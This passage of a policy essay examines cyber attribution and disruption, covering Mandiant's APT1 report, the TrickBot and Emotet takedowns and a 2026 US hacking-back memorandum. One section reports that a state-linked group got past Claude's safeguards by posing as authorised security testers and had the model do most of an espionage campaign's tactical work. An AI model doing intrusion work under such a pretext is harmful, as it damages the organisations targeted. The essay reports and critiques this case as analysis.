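The most plausible explanation is that Chinese reform and American pressure both reduced the intrusions, and that the reports mattered mainly because a government acted on them. Better attribution deters little when a response is unlikely, and the indictment was the first strong sign that a response had become more likely. FireEye's figures end in May 2016, too early to show whether the decline lasted.

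### What private attribution gives a government

The main benefit when companies name the attacker is that officials can discuss the evidence publicly. Mandiant used no classified information, so the committee leaders could endorse its findings openly, whereas the FBI had to withhold some of its evidence about the Sony hack.

Companies can also go public faster than governments. Google did so about four weeks after it detected the intrusion. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress did not directly accuse the Chinese military until May 2013, three months after Mandiant did.

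A company's accusation also gives officials some deniability. They can see how the accused state reacts before deciding whether to adopt the charge. But this works only if other states believe the company acted independently. The Internet Governance Project noted that Mandiant's founder and its chief security officer had both worked in US Air Force security or intelligence, and that outsiders could not tell to what extent the firm was acting for the government. If Beijing assumed that Washington had approved the report, Washington gained little by staying silent.

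But when a company names the attacker, the government loses control over timing. Mandiant decided when to publish, and it expected Unit 61398 to change its methods as a result. It released more than 3,000 technical indicators, such as domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Defenders could search their networks for these, but the hackers also learned what to replace. If an American intelligence agency was watching the same servers, it may have lost its view of them.

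Publication also puts pressure on the government to respond, because silence after a detailed public accusation can look like acceptance. If the accusation is wrong, that pressure could lead it to punish the wrong party. Thinkst also worried that if governments and the press accepted a low standard of proof against China, other countries could make equally weak accusations against the United States.

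The cases that companies choose to publish are also unrepresentative. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, examined 629 reports from commercial security firms and 71 from independent research centres, published between 2009 and 2019. Only 82 of the commercial reports, or 13%, discussed a threat to civil society, such as an attack on activists or journalists, and only 22, or 3.5%, made such a threat their main subject. Most of the independent centres' reports focused on civil society.

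According to Maschmeyer and colleagues, firms investigate only some threats, mostly those facing clients who can pay, and then publish only some of what they find. They have a commercial reason to prefer sophisticated attackers and famous victims, because a public report is partly an advertisement. The figures therefore measure which attacks get attention, and nobody knows the true number. Independent centres also choose their cases, and Deibert directs one of them, the Citizen Lab. Still, the gap is large enough to matter for deterrence. A government that relies on commercial reports will hear much more about stolen trade secrets than about hacked dissidents, so a state that attacks dissidents runs less risk of exposure. Google's 2010 disclosure was unusual in reporting attacks on activists, probably because they were its own users.

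### Anthropic names a customer

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. The operators bypassed Claude's safeguards by posing as security professionals doing authorised tests. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

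Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The full 13-page report describes the stages of the campaign, how Claude and its operators divided the work, and the kinds of software they used. In a shorter version, Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

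Anthropic published much less evidence than Mandiant had. It said in its summary that it had high confidence a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but did not explain why. It named no victims and released no technical indicators. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont told CyberScoop that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that the report left outsiders little to check. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also noted the missing indicators, which investigators usually publish so that other defenders can look for the same attack. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

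Other critics doubted that Claude could have done so much. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could, and some researchers suspected a marketing exercise. Later attacks have made this objection much weaker. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, from August 2026, describes a month-long operation that began in December 2025 and used Claude against Mexican government agencies. It also describes an AI-assisted attack on Taiwan by suspected China-linked groups. Dream, an Israeli AI company, published an analysis of that attack. These cases show that AI can do the work, but they provide no evidence that the Chinese state was behind the campaign Anthropic reported.

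Anthropic was also in a very different position from Mandiant. Mandiant worked for the victims and reconstructed the attacker's activity from traces on their networks and on hijacked servers. It could only publish its findings and hope that others would act on them. Anthropic's attacker was using Claude, so Anthropic had records of what the operators asked it to do and to whom, including failed attempts that the targets might never have noticed. Anthropic could also cut off the service without a court order or a government's help, which immediately raises the attacker's costs or lowers the chance of success in the inequality.

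An AI company also sees only part of an operation. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, so it would not know if the operators also used another company's model. It found signs that they had handed their access to victims' networks to other teams, whose work it could not follow. Closing the operators' accounts would not remove those teams from the networks. An account also does not reliably identify the state behind an operation, since customers can give false details and connect through other countries.

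An AI company's account is also harder for outsiders to check. Mandiant's indicators described traces on victims' networks that any defender could look for. When a model is misused, the most important evidence is in the company's customer records, and publishing those records could reveal the victims' secrets or teach others the method. A government or an independent laboratory could examine the records in confidence and confirm the conclusion, much as the intelligence committees did for Mandiant. Anthropic could also have explained why it blamed China without publishing the operators' conversations with Claude.

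The commercial incentives differ too. A security firm sells protection, so it benefits when attackers seem frightening. Anthropic's report was embarrassing because it had to admit that hackers had used deception to get past its safeguards, but it also showed how capable its product was. Anthropic also used the case to argue that defenders need models like Claude. Such disclosures have since become routine. A September 2026 misuse report from Anthropic covers more than 30 numbered groups, and AI companies have made similar accusations about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

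These reports have a selection bias of their own, because a company can only catch people who use its service. No supplier can notice or cut off an attacker who runs an open model on private machines. As AI companies get better at catching state hackers, the more careful hackers have a stronger reason to switch to open models. A fall in the number of groups that AI companies report would then be as hard to interpret as FireEye's count was in 2016.

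## TrickBot: Microsoft and Cyber Command against one botnet

Mandiant exposed APT1 but left the hackers' servers running. In autumn 2020, US Cyber Command and Microsoft went further against TrickBot, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices that an attacker controls remotely) run by a Russian-speaking criminal gang. Cyber Command, which conducts the US military's operations on computer networks, broke into the gang's servers, and Microsoft obtained a court order requiring hosting companies to switch servers off. The case is a useful test of American doctrine because several security firms watched the botnet throughout and published what they saw.

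### From restraint to constant contact

The United States based its 2011 cyber strategy on deterrence, holding back its own operations and relying on the threat of force. Fischerkeller and Harknett argued that restraint makes sense on land, where borders keep rivals apart, but not on networks, where contact is constant. They also pointed out that a cyber operation can do strategic harm without amounting to an armed attack.

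In 2018 the Defense Department adopted defend forward, the policy of disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, outside US networks, even when that activity falls short of armed conflict. Cyber Command carries out the policy through persistent engagement. *CYBER 101* (2022), by Cyber Command's press office, compares this to a navy sailing the seas or an air force patrolling the skies. The comparison makes persistent engagement look less intrusive than it is, because Cyber Command often has to enter somebody's computer, while a navy can patrol the high seas without entering anyone's property.

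Hunt-forward missions avoid that problem. A partner country invites Cyber Command's specialists to search its networks for intruders alongside its own staff. The command then publishes what they find, and software companies use the findings to fix flaws and block the intruders.

Companies therefore have a part in the doctrine, and some of its supporters want them to have a larger one. Goldman and Monarez argue in *Persistent Engagement and the Private Sector* that the doctrine could become a national strategy if the private sector is "a central player, rather than an afterthought". Goldman led the team that wrote Cyber Command's 2018 vision. But companies have reasons to be wary. Rovner (2020) notes in *More Aggressive and Less Ambitious* that some executives think the government takes their threat information and gives little back, and that firms competing for foreign customers don't want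 a reputation for working closely with the US military.

Persistent engagement lowers s and raises C in the inequality. It is a form of denial that the government carries out on the attacker's side of the network. One weakness as deterrence is that the harassment gives a group no reason to stop if Cyber Command will harass it whether or not it attacks, although it does leave the group less money and time for the next operation.

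### A botnet for hire

TrickBot appeared in 2016 as a program for robbing bank accounts. When someone with an infected computer visited a bank's website, it secretly took over the browser and copied the login details. Its operators kept adding modules and rented out access to infected machines so that other criminals could install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to *Persistently Engaging TrickBot* (Chesney, 2020), one to three million devices may have been infected. Customers needed an established record in the criminal underworld, and North Korean agents seem to have got access at least once.

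In September 2020 criminals used TrickBot in an attack on Universal Health Services, which runs more than 400 facilities in the United States and Britain. The ransomware, Ryuk, forced staff back to paper records. Officials also worried that ransomware could disrupt the presidential election on 3 November by locking a county out of its voter rolls or stopping it from reporting results. But *Microsoft takes down a risk to the election* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2020) reports that, according to officials, nobody had yet used TrickBot against voting systems, and public reports mentioned no intelligence that anyone planned to.

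### Cyber Command's false address

On 22 September someone with access to TrickBot's control servers sent the infected computers a new configuration file. It gave the servers' address as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to mean itself, so a machine that applied the file would lose contact with the gang. This happened again on 1 October. Someone also added millions of fake victims to the gang's database, apparently to make the real ones harder to find. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2020) first reported the story on 2 October, without knowing who was responsible.

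A week later, four unnamed officials told the Washington Post that Cyber Command was responsible. The command declined to comment. *Cyber Command has sought to disrupt the world’s largest botnet* (Nakashima, 2020) reports that the officials expected only to distract TrickBot's operators for a while, not to destroy the botnet. Chesney thought the operation was the first publicly confirmed case of the command disrupting a non-state group outside an armed conflict.

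The false address also went to infected computers in the United States. If the officials were right, the military was changing settings in malware on private American computers, probably without the owners' knowledge. The owners benefited, but nobody has reported that a judge approved the operation. The FBI, by contrast, has since obtained court orders before removing malware from private devices.

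### Microsoft's court order

Microsoft had been investigating TrickBot for months. Its vice president Tom Burt told Federal News Network that the company had referred the case to the FBI in April. It analysed about 61,000 samples of the malware and worked out the exact internet addresses of the control servers. It then used a method that its Digital Crimes Unit had developed over a decade, the civil takedown, in which a company uses a lawsuit to cut an attacker off from the servers it controls. TrickBot was the unit's 23rd disruption since 2010. The procedure has six steps:

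1. The company files a complaint in a federal court. It usually can't name the operators, so it sues "John Does". Microsoft's co-plaintiff was FS-ISAC, a group through which financial firms share threat information, and they filed in the Eastern District of Virginia, where both had customers whom the botnet had harmed.
2. The complaint makes claims that a private party can bring. garwarner (2020), in *Trickbot on the Ropes Part 2*, lists nine. Two rest on computer crime and privacy statutes, three on trademark law and one on copyright. The other three are much older claims about interfering with someone's property, taking it, or profiting unfairly from it.
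3. The company asks for a temporary restraining order, preferably before the operators hear about the case and move their servers. The court had sealed another Microsoft case that July, as U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause Re Preliminary Injunction* (2020) shows. Experts supply sworn evidence. An engineer at the network company Lumen testified that nine TrickBot servers had stayed online after more than 100 abuse complaints about each.
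4. The judge orders third parties to act. On 6 October Microsoft got its order, in which Judge Anthony Trenga told nine data centres and hosting providers to block the botnet's traffic and disable its servers, according to Washington Examiner's *Microsoft and partners shut down major botnet*. If a botnet relies on domain names, the company can ask for control of those too, as Microsoft (2026) did in a case it filed in June of that year.
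5. The company goes back for further orders when the operators set up new servers.
6. If the operators never appear in court, the judge can make the ban permanent. U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) is an example from another Microsoft case, in which nobody filed an objection.

The copyright claim was new. TrickBot's developers had built the malware with Microsoft's development kits. More countries have copyright laws than computer crime laws, and Microsoft said in *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020) that the claim would let it bring similar cases in more of the world.

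Courts have been receptive. When the U.S. Department of Justice requested an order against the Dridex botnet, it noted that Microsoft had won an injunction in each of its earlier civil cases of this kind. This is probably partly because anonymous criminals seldom appear in court to contest the requests.

A civil takedown differs from hacking back because a judge orders hosting companies to act on machines they own. The state lends its authority to the company seeking the takedown without having to investigate the attackers, accuse a foreign government or use force. But an American court can compel only providers within its jurisdiction, so Microsoft had to persuade foreign hosting companies and telephone carriers to help. Intel 471, a security firm tracking the botnet, believed Microsoft had succeeded with some of them.

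Microsoft and Cyber Command do not seem to have worked together. Sanger and Perlroth report that Microsoft discovered Cyber Command's operation as it began its own. CyberScoop's *Cyber Command, Microsoft take action against TrickBot botnet before Election Day* reports that Microsoft and its partner ESET, a Slovak security firm, called their effort separate from the government's. The Department of Homeland Security did advise Cyber Command on when to strike.

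This lack of coordination may have helped the gang. In Intel 471's *That was quick* (2020), the firm's chief operating officer, Jason Passwaters, warned that every failed takedown shows criminals where their weaknesses are. Cyber Command made two such attempts in the fortnight before Microsoft got its court order.

### How quickly the gang recovered

The operators restored working configuration files within 24 hours of Cyber Command's first strike. The second strike annoyed them and its damage took longer to repair, but most activity resumed within two or three days. They lost an unknown number of infected computers but kept access to the networks they valued most, because they had already installed other tools there.

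Microsoft's campaign did more damage. *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that by 18 October Microsoft had disabled 94% of TrickBot's critical infrastructure, or 120 of 128 servers. It had found 69 servers at the start and disabled 62 of them. The gang tried to add 59 more, almost as fast as it lost the old ones, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. It once identified and disabled new servers in under three hours, and one hosting provider acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft.

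The 94% covers only servers that Microsoft had identified. Lumen's engineer had counted 502 addresses that acted as TrickBot controllers at some point, 99 of them new in August. Outside observers saw a less steady decline. Intel 471 found TrickBot spreading again on 14 October, with help from another botnet, Emotet. On 19 October none of the servers listed in the newest sample responded, but Arghire (2020) reports that others still worked in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan.

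By 6 November, three days after the election, Intel 471 could not find any working control servers, but a new version of TrickBot appeared three days later. The gang had also found a substitute. Intel 471's *Trickbot down, but is it out?* (2020) reports that investigators of a new wave of Ryuk ransomware attacks were finding BazarLoader, a program that shared code and servers with TrickBot. In the week of the election, the operation looked successful at disabling servers, but it is much harder to see that it reduced ransomware attacks.

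The recovery continued into 2021. *TrickBot is Dead. Long Live TrickBot!* (Arsene and Tudorica, 2020) reported that the operators had changed how the malware communicated and were using MikroTik routers as part of the control network. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021) at the security firm Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims in the eleven months after the takedown and ranked TrickBot as the most common malware in three of those months.

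The operators switched off their own servers in February 2022. The Record's *TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity* explains that security products had become so good at detecting the malware that the gang struggled to infect computers and sell access to them. Ordinary defensive work by security companies seems to have done more lasting harm to TrickBot than either operation in 2020.

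The speed of recovery matters in the inequality because a botnet earns money only while it runs. Suppose the prize of 100 in the starting case arrives evenly over ten weeks. A takedown that ends the income after two weeks cuts sB from 50 to 10, and the result falls from +24 to −16. If the gang loses only one week, sB falls to 45 and the result is still +19, less whatever the gang spends on rebuilding. Ignoring that expense, the defender would have to keep the botnet offline for almost half the time before running it stopped being worthwhile. One strike every few weeks falls far short of that if the operators recover in three days.

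### Emotet: police in several countries

In January 2021 authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took control of Emotet. Eurojust and Europol, the EU's agencies for judicial and police cooperation, coordinated them, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The police captured at least 700 servers, according to Paganini's *Operation Reacharound* (2021), and arrested two people. German police then used the captured servers to send infected devices a module that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021).

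| | Cyber Command against TrickBot | Microsoft against TrickBot | Police against Emotet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | September 2020 | October 2020 | January 2021 |
| Method | False server address, fake records | Court orders, cooperation from hosts | Capture of servers, arrests, mass removal of malware |
| Infected devices | Some lost contact with the gang | Most stayed infected at first | Police uninstalled the malware |
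| Recovery | One to three days | New infections within days, though with far fewer servers | About ten months |

The police did most of what Intel 471 had recommended after the TrickBot operations, which was to arrest people, act in many countries at once and clean the infected machines. Cleaning the machines was especially important because a botnet's owners can rent new servers in an afternoon, but they have to rebuild the botnet if they lose the infected devices.

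TrickBot helped them do that. In November 2021, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, TrickBot began installing Emotet on computers it already controlled. Emotet had done the same for TrickBot a year earlier. The operation against Emotet was more thorough and disrupted it for ten months, compared with a few days for the operation against TrickBot. But the criminals whom the TrickBot operation had failed to stop helped Emotet return.

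Arrests were harder in TrickBot's case. In February 2022 a Ukrainian researcher leaked the internal chats of Conti, a ransomware gang whose leaders overlapped with TrickBot's. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Russian authorities protected Conti from prosecution as long as it left Russian organisations alone. In 2023, more than two years after the takedown, the United States and United Kingdom sanctioned seven TrickBot members (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *United States and United Kingdom Sanction Members of Russia-Based Trickbot Cybercrime Gang*). American prosecutors also charged several Russians (U.S. Department of Justice, *Multiple Foreign Nationals Charged in Connection with Trickbot Malware*). TrickBot was still among the targets when police in several countries moved against a group of botnets in May 2025, according to Spamhaus (2025).

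### Disruption without restraint

There is good evidence that persistent engagement can disrupt attackers, but poor evidence that it changes what they want to do. TrickBot's operators spent weeks rebuilding when they could have been robbing people. But Alex Holden, whose company Hold Security monitored the gang, said that some members reacted by discussing ransoms of 100% or 150% of a victim's annual revenue, up from the usual 10% or so.

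Soon after the operation became public, Chesney offered two defences of it. He argued that Cyber Command could repeat it, since operators who regained control of their machines might also restore the command's access. He also suggested that the strike might have been a warning to leave the election alone. Nobody can tell whether such a warning worked, because nobody has shown that the gang meant to interfere.

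Cyber Command has varied in whether it claims to deter attacks. In its 2018 vision, it expected persistent action to "influence the calculations of our adversaries" and deter aggression. Two years later its commander, General Paul Nakasone, and his adviser Michael Sulmeyer described the approach in an article. Rovner, a former scholar-in-residence at the command, noticed that the article never used the word "deterrence". Nakasone and Sulmeyer wanted to make adversaries less effective, whatever those adversaries intended. Rovner thought this was a wiser aim than deterrence, and by that standard the TrickBot operation was a partial success. But in 2022 the command's press office again wrote that the approach "prevents" adversaries from launching destructive attacks, and nothing in the TrickBot case supports that claim.

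Rovner also asked how Cyber Command would know whether persistent engagement was working. The command shares a headquarters with the National Security Agency, which can spy on how targets react, so it may have better evidence than outsiders, but it has published little. Nakasone and Sulmeyer wrote that the command had disrupted a concerted effort to undermine the 2018 midterm elections, but outsiders don't know what foreign adversaries had planned or how hard they tried.

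Other critics, such as Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, have warned of friction with allies when American operators work inside their networks. TrickBot's control servers were in many countries, and Cyber Command reportedly hacked them around the world. It is not publicly known whether it asked the governments concerned for permission. Nakasone and Sulmeyer answered such worries by pointing to hunt-forward missions, which take place by invitation. Their answer is fair for those missions but doesn't address other operations.

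Another risk is escalation, which Jason Healey of Columbia University has stressed. Klimburg argues that the doctrine effectively encourages cyber conflict, and so helps those who want governments to take over the management of the internet. Nakasone and Sulmeyer replied that the command assesses the risks of every operation and that doing nothing is also risky. TrickBot is weak evidence either way, because a criminal gang cannot escalate as a state can. Rovner seems right that aggressive operations may be safe enough in peacetime but dangerous in a crisis, when a rival could mistake them for the start of an attack.

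Supporters of persistent engagement have since given deterrence a larger role. Fischerkeller, in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, wants defence, persistence and deterrence to work together. The Defense Department, by contrast, conceded in its 2023 cyber strategy that cyber capabilities held in reserve have little deterrent effect on their own. The two positions are compatible if sanctions, prosecutions and conventional forces are used for deterrence and cyber operations for disruption. It is still unknown whether this combination works, and Hurel and Mott (2025) find it unclear whether deterrence measures have meaningfully reduced the number or severity of attacks on critical infrastructure.

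The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released in March, continues the practice of "defend forward" and "persistent engagement" but uses neither term. In it, the administration promises to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems" and to punish them, including with responses outside cyberspace. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy.

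The larger change may be in what the administration expects of companies. It wants to "unleash the private sector" with incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, which could include companies acting under government direction. Microsoft's lawsuit would count as this kind of disruption, but so would operations much closer to Cyber Command's. The seven-page strategy gives no details of the incentives. The White House says the strategy's pillars will guide "measures for success", but the strategy doesn't list any.

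### AI models and takedowns

The White House also promises to secure the data, infrastructure and models behind American leadership in AI. The methods used against TrickBot in 2020 could work against some threats to them. A botnet is vulnerable because its owner has to stay in contact with it. A hacker who uses a company's AI model through an account also depends on a connection, and the company can cut it by closing the account, as Anthropic did. If thieves rented American servers to run a stolen model, or to store its files before moving them abroad, the company could ask a court to have the servers disabled.

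A foreign data centre that trains or runs models could also be disrupted, but no American judge could order its owner to switch it off. Cyber Command could attack it, but at far greater risk than when it attacked a gang's rented servers, because the owner might be a government. Other states could also use the reasoning behind defend forward. A rival that regarded an American model as a cyber weapon could attack the privately owned data centre running it and claim to be stopping a threat at its source.

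Unlike a botnet, copied weights can run on a thief's private machines without any outside server that could be disabled. Destroying one copy helps only if it is the last, which nobody could verify. TrickBot's operators similarly kept what they had already stolen. They had lost contact with many of their victims' computers, but they still had passwords, financial records and other data from more than 2.7 million systems. Holden said this was why their ransomware business had not slowed down.

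A botnet takedown lowers B by interrupting the operators' income, but a thief who copies model weights gets most of B at once. Later disruption can still make the model harder to run at scale, for example by cutting off the thief's supply of computing power, but it can't recover the file. The best time to act is before the copy is complete, either by disabling the intruders' servers in advance or by breaking the connection during the transfer. Cyber Command may see the servers first, and the company is likely to see the transfer first. In 2020 Microsoft could learn late about a government operation and still spend weeks chasing replacement servers, but by the time an AI company learned of one, the weights might already have been copied.

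## Hacking back: from the ban to the 2026 memorandum

Microsoft went to court over TrickBot because American law barred it from breaking into the gang's servers, as Cyber Command did. When a company enters or disrupts an attacker's systems without the owner's permission, it is called hacking back. In August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that would let selected companies hack back as government contractors.

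### Where defence becomes a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. 1030), the main American anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to damage one deliberately by sending it code, with no exception for victims of hacking. In *Cyber Offense*, Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) imagine an email company that has mapped a ransomware gang's servers and found a flaw that could release decryption keys to the gang's victims. Staff who attacked the gang's network could go to federal prison, and anyone whose computer they damaged by mistake could sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, but only for people who misuse an account they are entitled to use.

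In practice, the legal risk begins at the edge of a company's own network. Aspen Digital's *Understanding Offensive Cyber Action* also classes measures inside a network as defence, however active, and measures outside it as offence. A company may set up a honeypot, a decoy system that records whoever enters it, or hide a canary token in a file to report an intruder's internet address when someone opens it. But if thieves take the file and the token keeps reporting from their computer, the company may have broken the law. An AI company that hid a token among its model weights would face the same problem. A beacon, a program that sends back information from the attacker's device, may violate wiretap laws as well. It is illegal to enter the attacker's server to retrieve stolen data, to wipe the server, or to flood it with traffic.

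Congress has considered relaxing the ban. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have allowed beacons and let victims who notified the FBI enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack. It would not have let them destroy other people's data, and innocent computer owners could still have sued them. Neither version got out of committee.

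### The argument over the ban

Supporters of hacking back think the current system deters too little because ransomware gangs in Russia seldom face an American court. Some victims are large companies with intelligence capabilities close to a state's, according to *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Uren (2026), in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, writes that the FBI can tackle only the highest-priority groups, while the National Security Agency and Cyber Command concentrate on foreign intelligence and war. Nobody is disrupting the hundreds of other criminal groups.

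The administration's main evidence is that American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. These losses show that the problem is large, but not that hacking would reduce it. Many of the crimes are frauds and impersonation scams, and criminals can probably replace a scam website even faster than TrickBot's operators replaced their servers.

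Opponents reply that a victim often doesn't know whose computer it would be attacking. Attackers use hijacked machines and rent space in data centres shared with ordinary businesses. In WNYC's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security firm Veracode, worries that a company could aim at a criminal's server and take down a hospital's. Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, points out that such operations would break the laws of many of the countries where the computers are. A mistaken target might also hit back. *Going on the offensive* (Bogaciov, 2026) warns of a cycle of retaliation and reports that the companies in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, oppose private hacking back.

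The risk to third parties is the hardest of these objections to answer, because it remains even when the company has identified the attacker correctly. Better intelligence would reduce misattribution, but the gang's files would still be on a machine that other people use.

*Partners or Provocateurs?* (Seymour and Wales, 2025) reports that by 2025 American officials were reconsidering whether only the government should conduct offensive operations. Some Republicans in Congress wanted to revive letters of marque, the commissions that once let private shipowners capture enemy vessels and profit from the cargo. The Constitution lets Congress grant them. Representative David Schweikert's bill for a cyber version has been in committee since August 2025. Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced another in July 2026. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) quotes Lee's promise that hackers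 would be "splitting the profits with the federal government". A share of the profits would attract companies, but it would also reward them for choosing targets by wealth rather than by the danger they pose.

### What Trump signed on 12 August

In March 2026, without waiting for Congress, Trump issued Executive Order 14390. In it he ordered the government to plan how to disrupt and dismantle foreign cybercrime groups, and set up a cybercrime cell in the National Coordination Center, part of an interagency task force on homeland security. The administration promised in that month's cyber strategy to "unleash the private sector", but National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross later said he was not talking about companies engaging in an offensive campaign, CyberScoop reported.

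Five months later, in the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, Trump ordered the centre to set up a programme for companies to do just that, under government control. They may carry out two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a computer without the owner's permission to collect information. In an effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data. Two directors run the programme, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. The main clauses are these:

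| Clause | Rule | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a)(ii) | Each company signs a contract with one of the two departments, which vet it | Who pays, and how much |
| 3(a)(xiv) | The directors review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts | How closely officials supervise it afterwards |
| 3(a)(iv) | The departments may demand a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which a company loses if it breaks its contract | Whether they will demand one, and for which breaches a company would lose it |
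| 2(a)(i) and 4(b) | The directors may not approve "Critical Outcomes", meaning likely death or serious injury, or effects that amount to a use of force or armed attack | How they will judge what is likely |
| 4(c) | Officials assume a foreign group is not state-run unless "clear intelligence" shows that it is | How clear the intelligence has to be |
| 3(a)(x) | A company that exceeds its approval stops, limits its use of what it collected, and reports at once | What remedy an affected American would have |

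Some of these limits are looser than they appear. The departments decide whether to ask for the bond, although several commentators describe it as compulsory. The "Critical Outcomes" rule prohibits operations near the armed attack threshold, but states disagree about where that threshold is. The United States might therefore allow an operation that wiped a foreign company's records even if France considered it too close to an armed attack.

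### Contractors or privateers

The programme hires companies to hack on the government's behalf and does not license victims to retaliate. A company can propose an operation but can't decide on its own to carry one out, and nothing in the memorandum entitles it to keep what it seizes. The ban still applies in full outside the programme. Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, expects the participants to be mostly defence contractors and small specialist hacking firms. A company that has been robbed is more likely to supply them with information than to take part.

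The memorandum has companies act under federal direction because a president cannot repeal a criminal statute. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Trump's lawyers wrote the memorandum to fit that exemption, on the theory that a company under federal direction is carrying out the agency's activity. Hardy notes that no court has ruled on whether the exemption covers a private company.

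Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, rejects the theory in an essay for Aspen Digital. He points out that in 1776 the Continental Congress required privateers to post bonds of $5,000, or $10,000 for larger ships, and he thinks a government that requires such a bond is running a privateering programme. The comparison proves little, because a bond doesn't determine who controls the company. His argument about supervision is stronger. Officials sign off at the start, but once the operation is under way the company has to notice its own mistakes, stop, and report them. If a judge decided that this did not amount to government control, the exemption might not apply and the company's staff could be guilty of a computer crime.

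Even a properly supervised company would have limited protection. The memorandum does not address prosecution under state or foreign law, lawsuits by third parties, or the effect on a company's insurance. Chertoff adds that under a recent Supreme Court decision, contractors have no immunity for conduct the government didn't order or authorise. In IST's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said companies are "buying a lot of risk without much protection." Companies could even lose some of their existing legal powers, because Congress gave network providers those powers to defend themselves, not to act for the government.

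### A ransomware gang in Russia

A hypothetical case shows how the approvals would work. A gang in St Petersburg has locked the files of an American hospital chain. Leaked chats show that its leader sometimes passes stolen data to a Russian intelligence officer, and American analysts suspect that the officer also gives orders.

1. The hospital chain hands its records of the attack to a participating company under a commercial agreement, which the company must disclose to the National Coordination Center.
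2. The company proposes two operations. In the first it would secretly enter the gang's control server and copy the decryption keys. In the second it would wipe the server.
3. Officials decide whether the gang is a permitted target. Here they apply the presumption that it is not state-run.
4. Other agencies check for conflicts. The National Security Agency may already be reading the same server, or prosecutors may be about to charge the leader.
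5. The Justice Department checks whether the operation affects Americans or the country's legal obligations. If the gang also rents a server in Virginia, the company may need a judge's permission to touch it.
6. The directors consider what could go wrong. If wiping the server would probably shut down a Russian hospital and injure patients, they may not approve it.
7. The directors approve the operation in writing and the company begins. If it finds itself inside an American firm's computer, it must stop and report.

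The gang would pass the third step easily. The memorandum excludes a group only if it is "an institutional part of a foreign government" or "wholly operated" under one's direction. A gang that robs hospitals for itself and does favours for an intelligence officer is neither, so it would be a permitted target even if the analysts were certain of its link to the officer. Even if the gang were a front for the intelligence service, officials would assume that it wasn't until they had clear intelligence that it was. CSIS is therefore wrong to say that the memorandum forbids operations against state-associated groups. Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026), in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, correctly read it as covering criminals with state support.

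This risks escalation, because the presumption does not change what Moscow believes. If the company wiped a server that Russian intelligence was using, Russia would see an attack on its own operation by a company with written orders from the US Justice Department. Closer federal supervision strengthens the company's legal defence at home but makes it harder for Washington to deny responsibility abroad. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that governments that work with criminals could respond with more attacks, including on the participating companies.

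The risk also grows with the number of operations. Suppose each approved target has a 10% chance of being state-run, and the targets are unconnected. After 20 operations, the chance of having hit at least one state-run group is about 88%. Most such mistakes might go unnoticed or bring only a protest, but a programme meant to reach hundreds of groups would probably make some.

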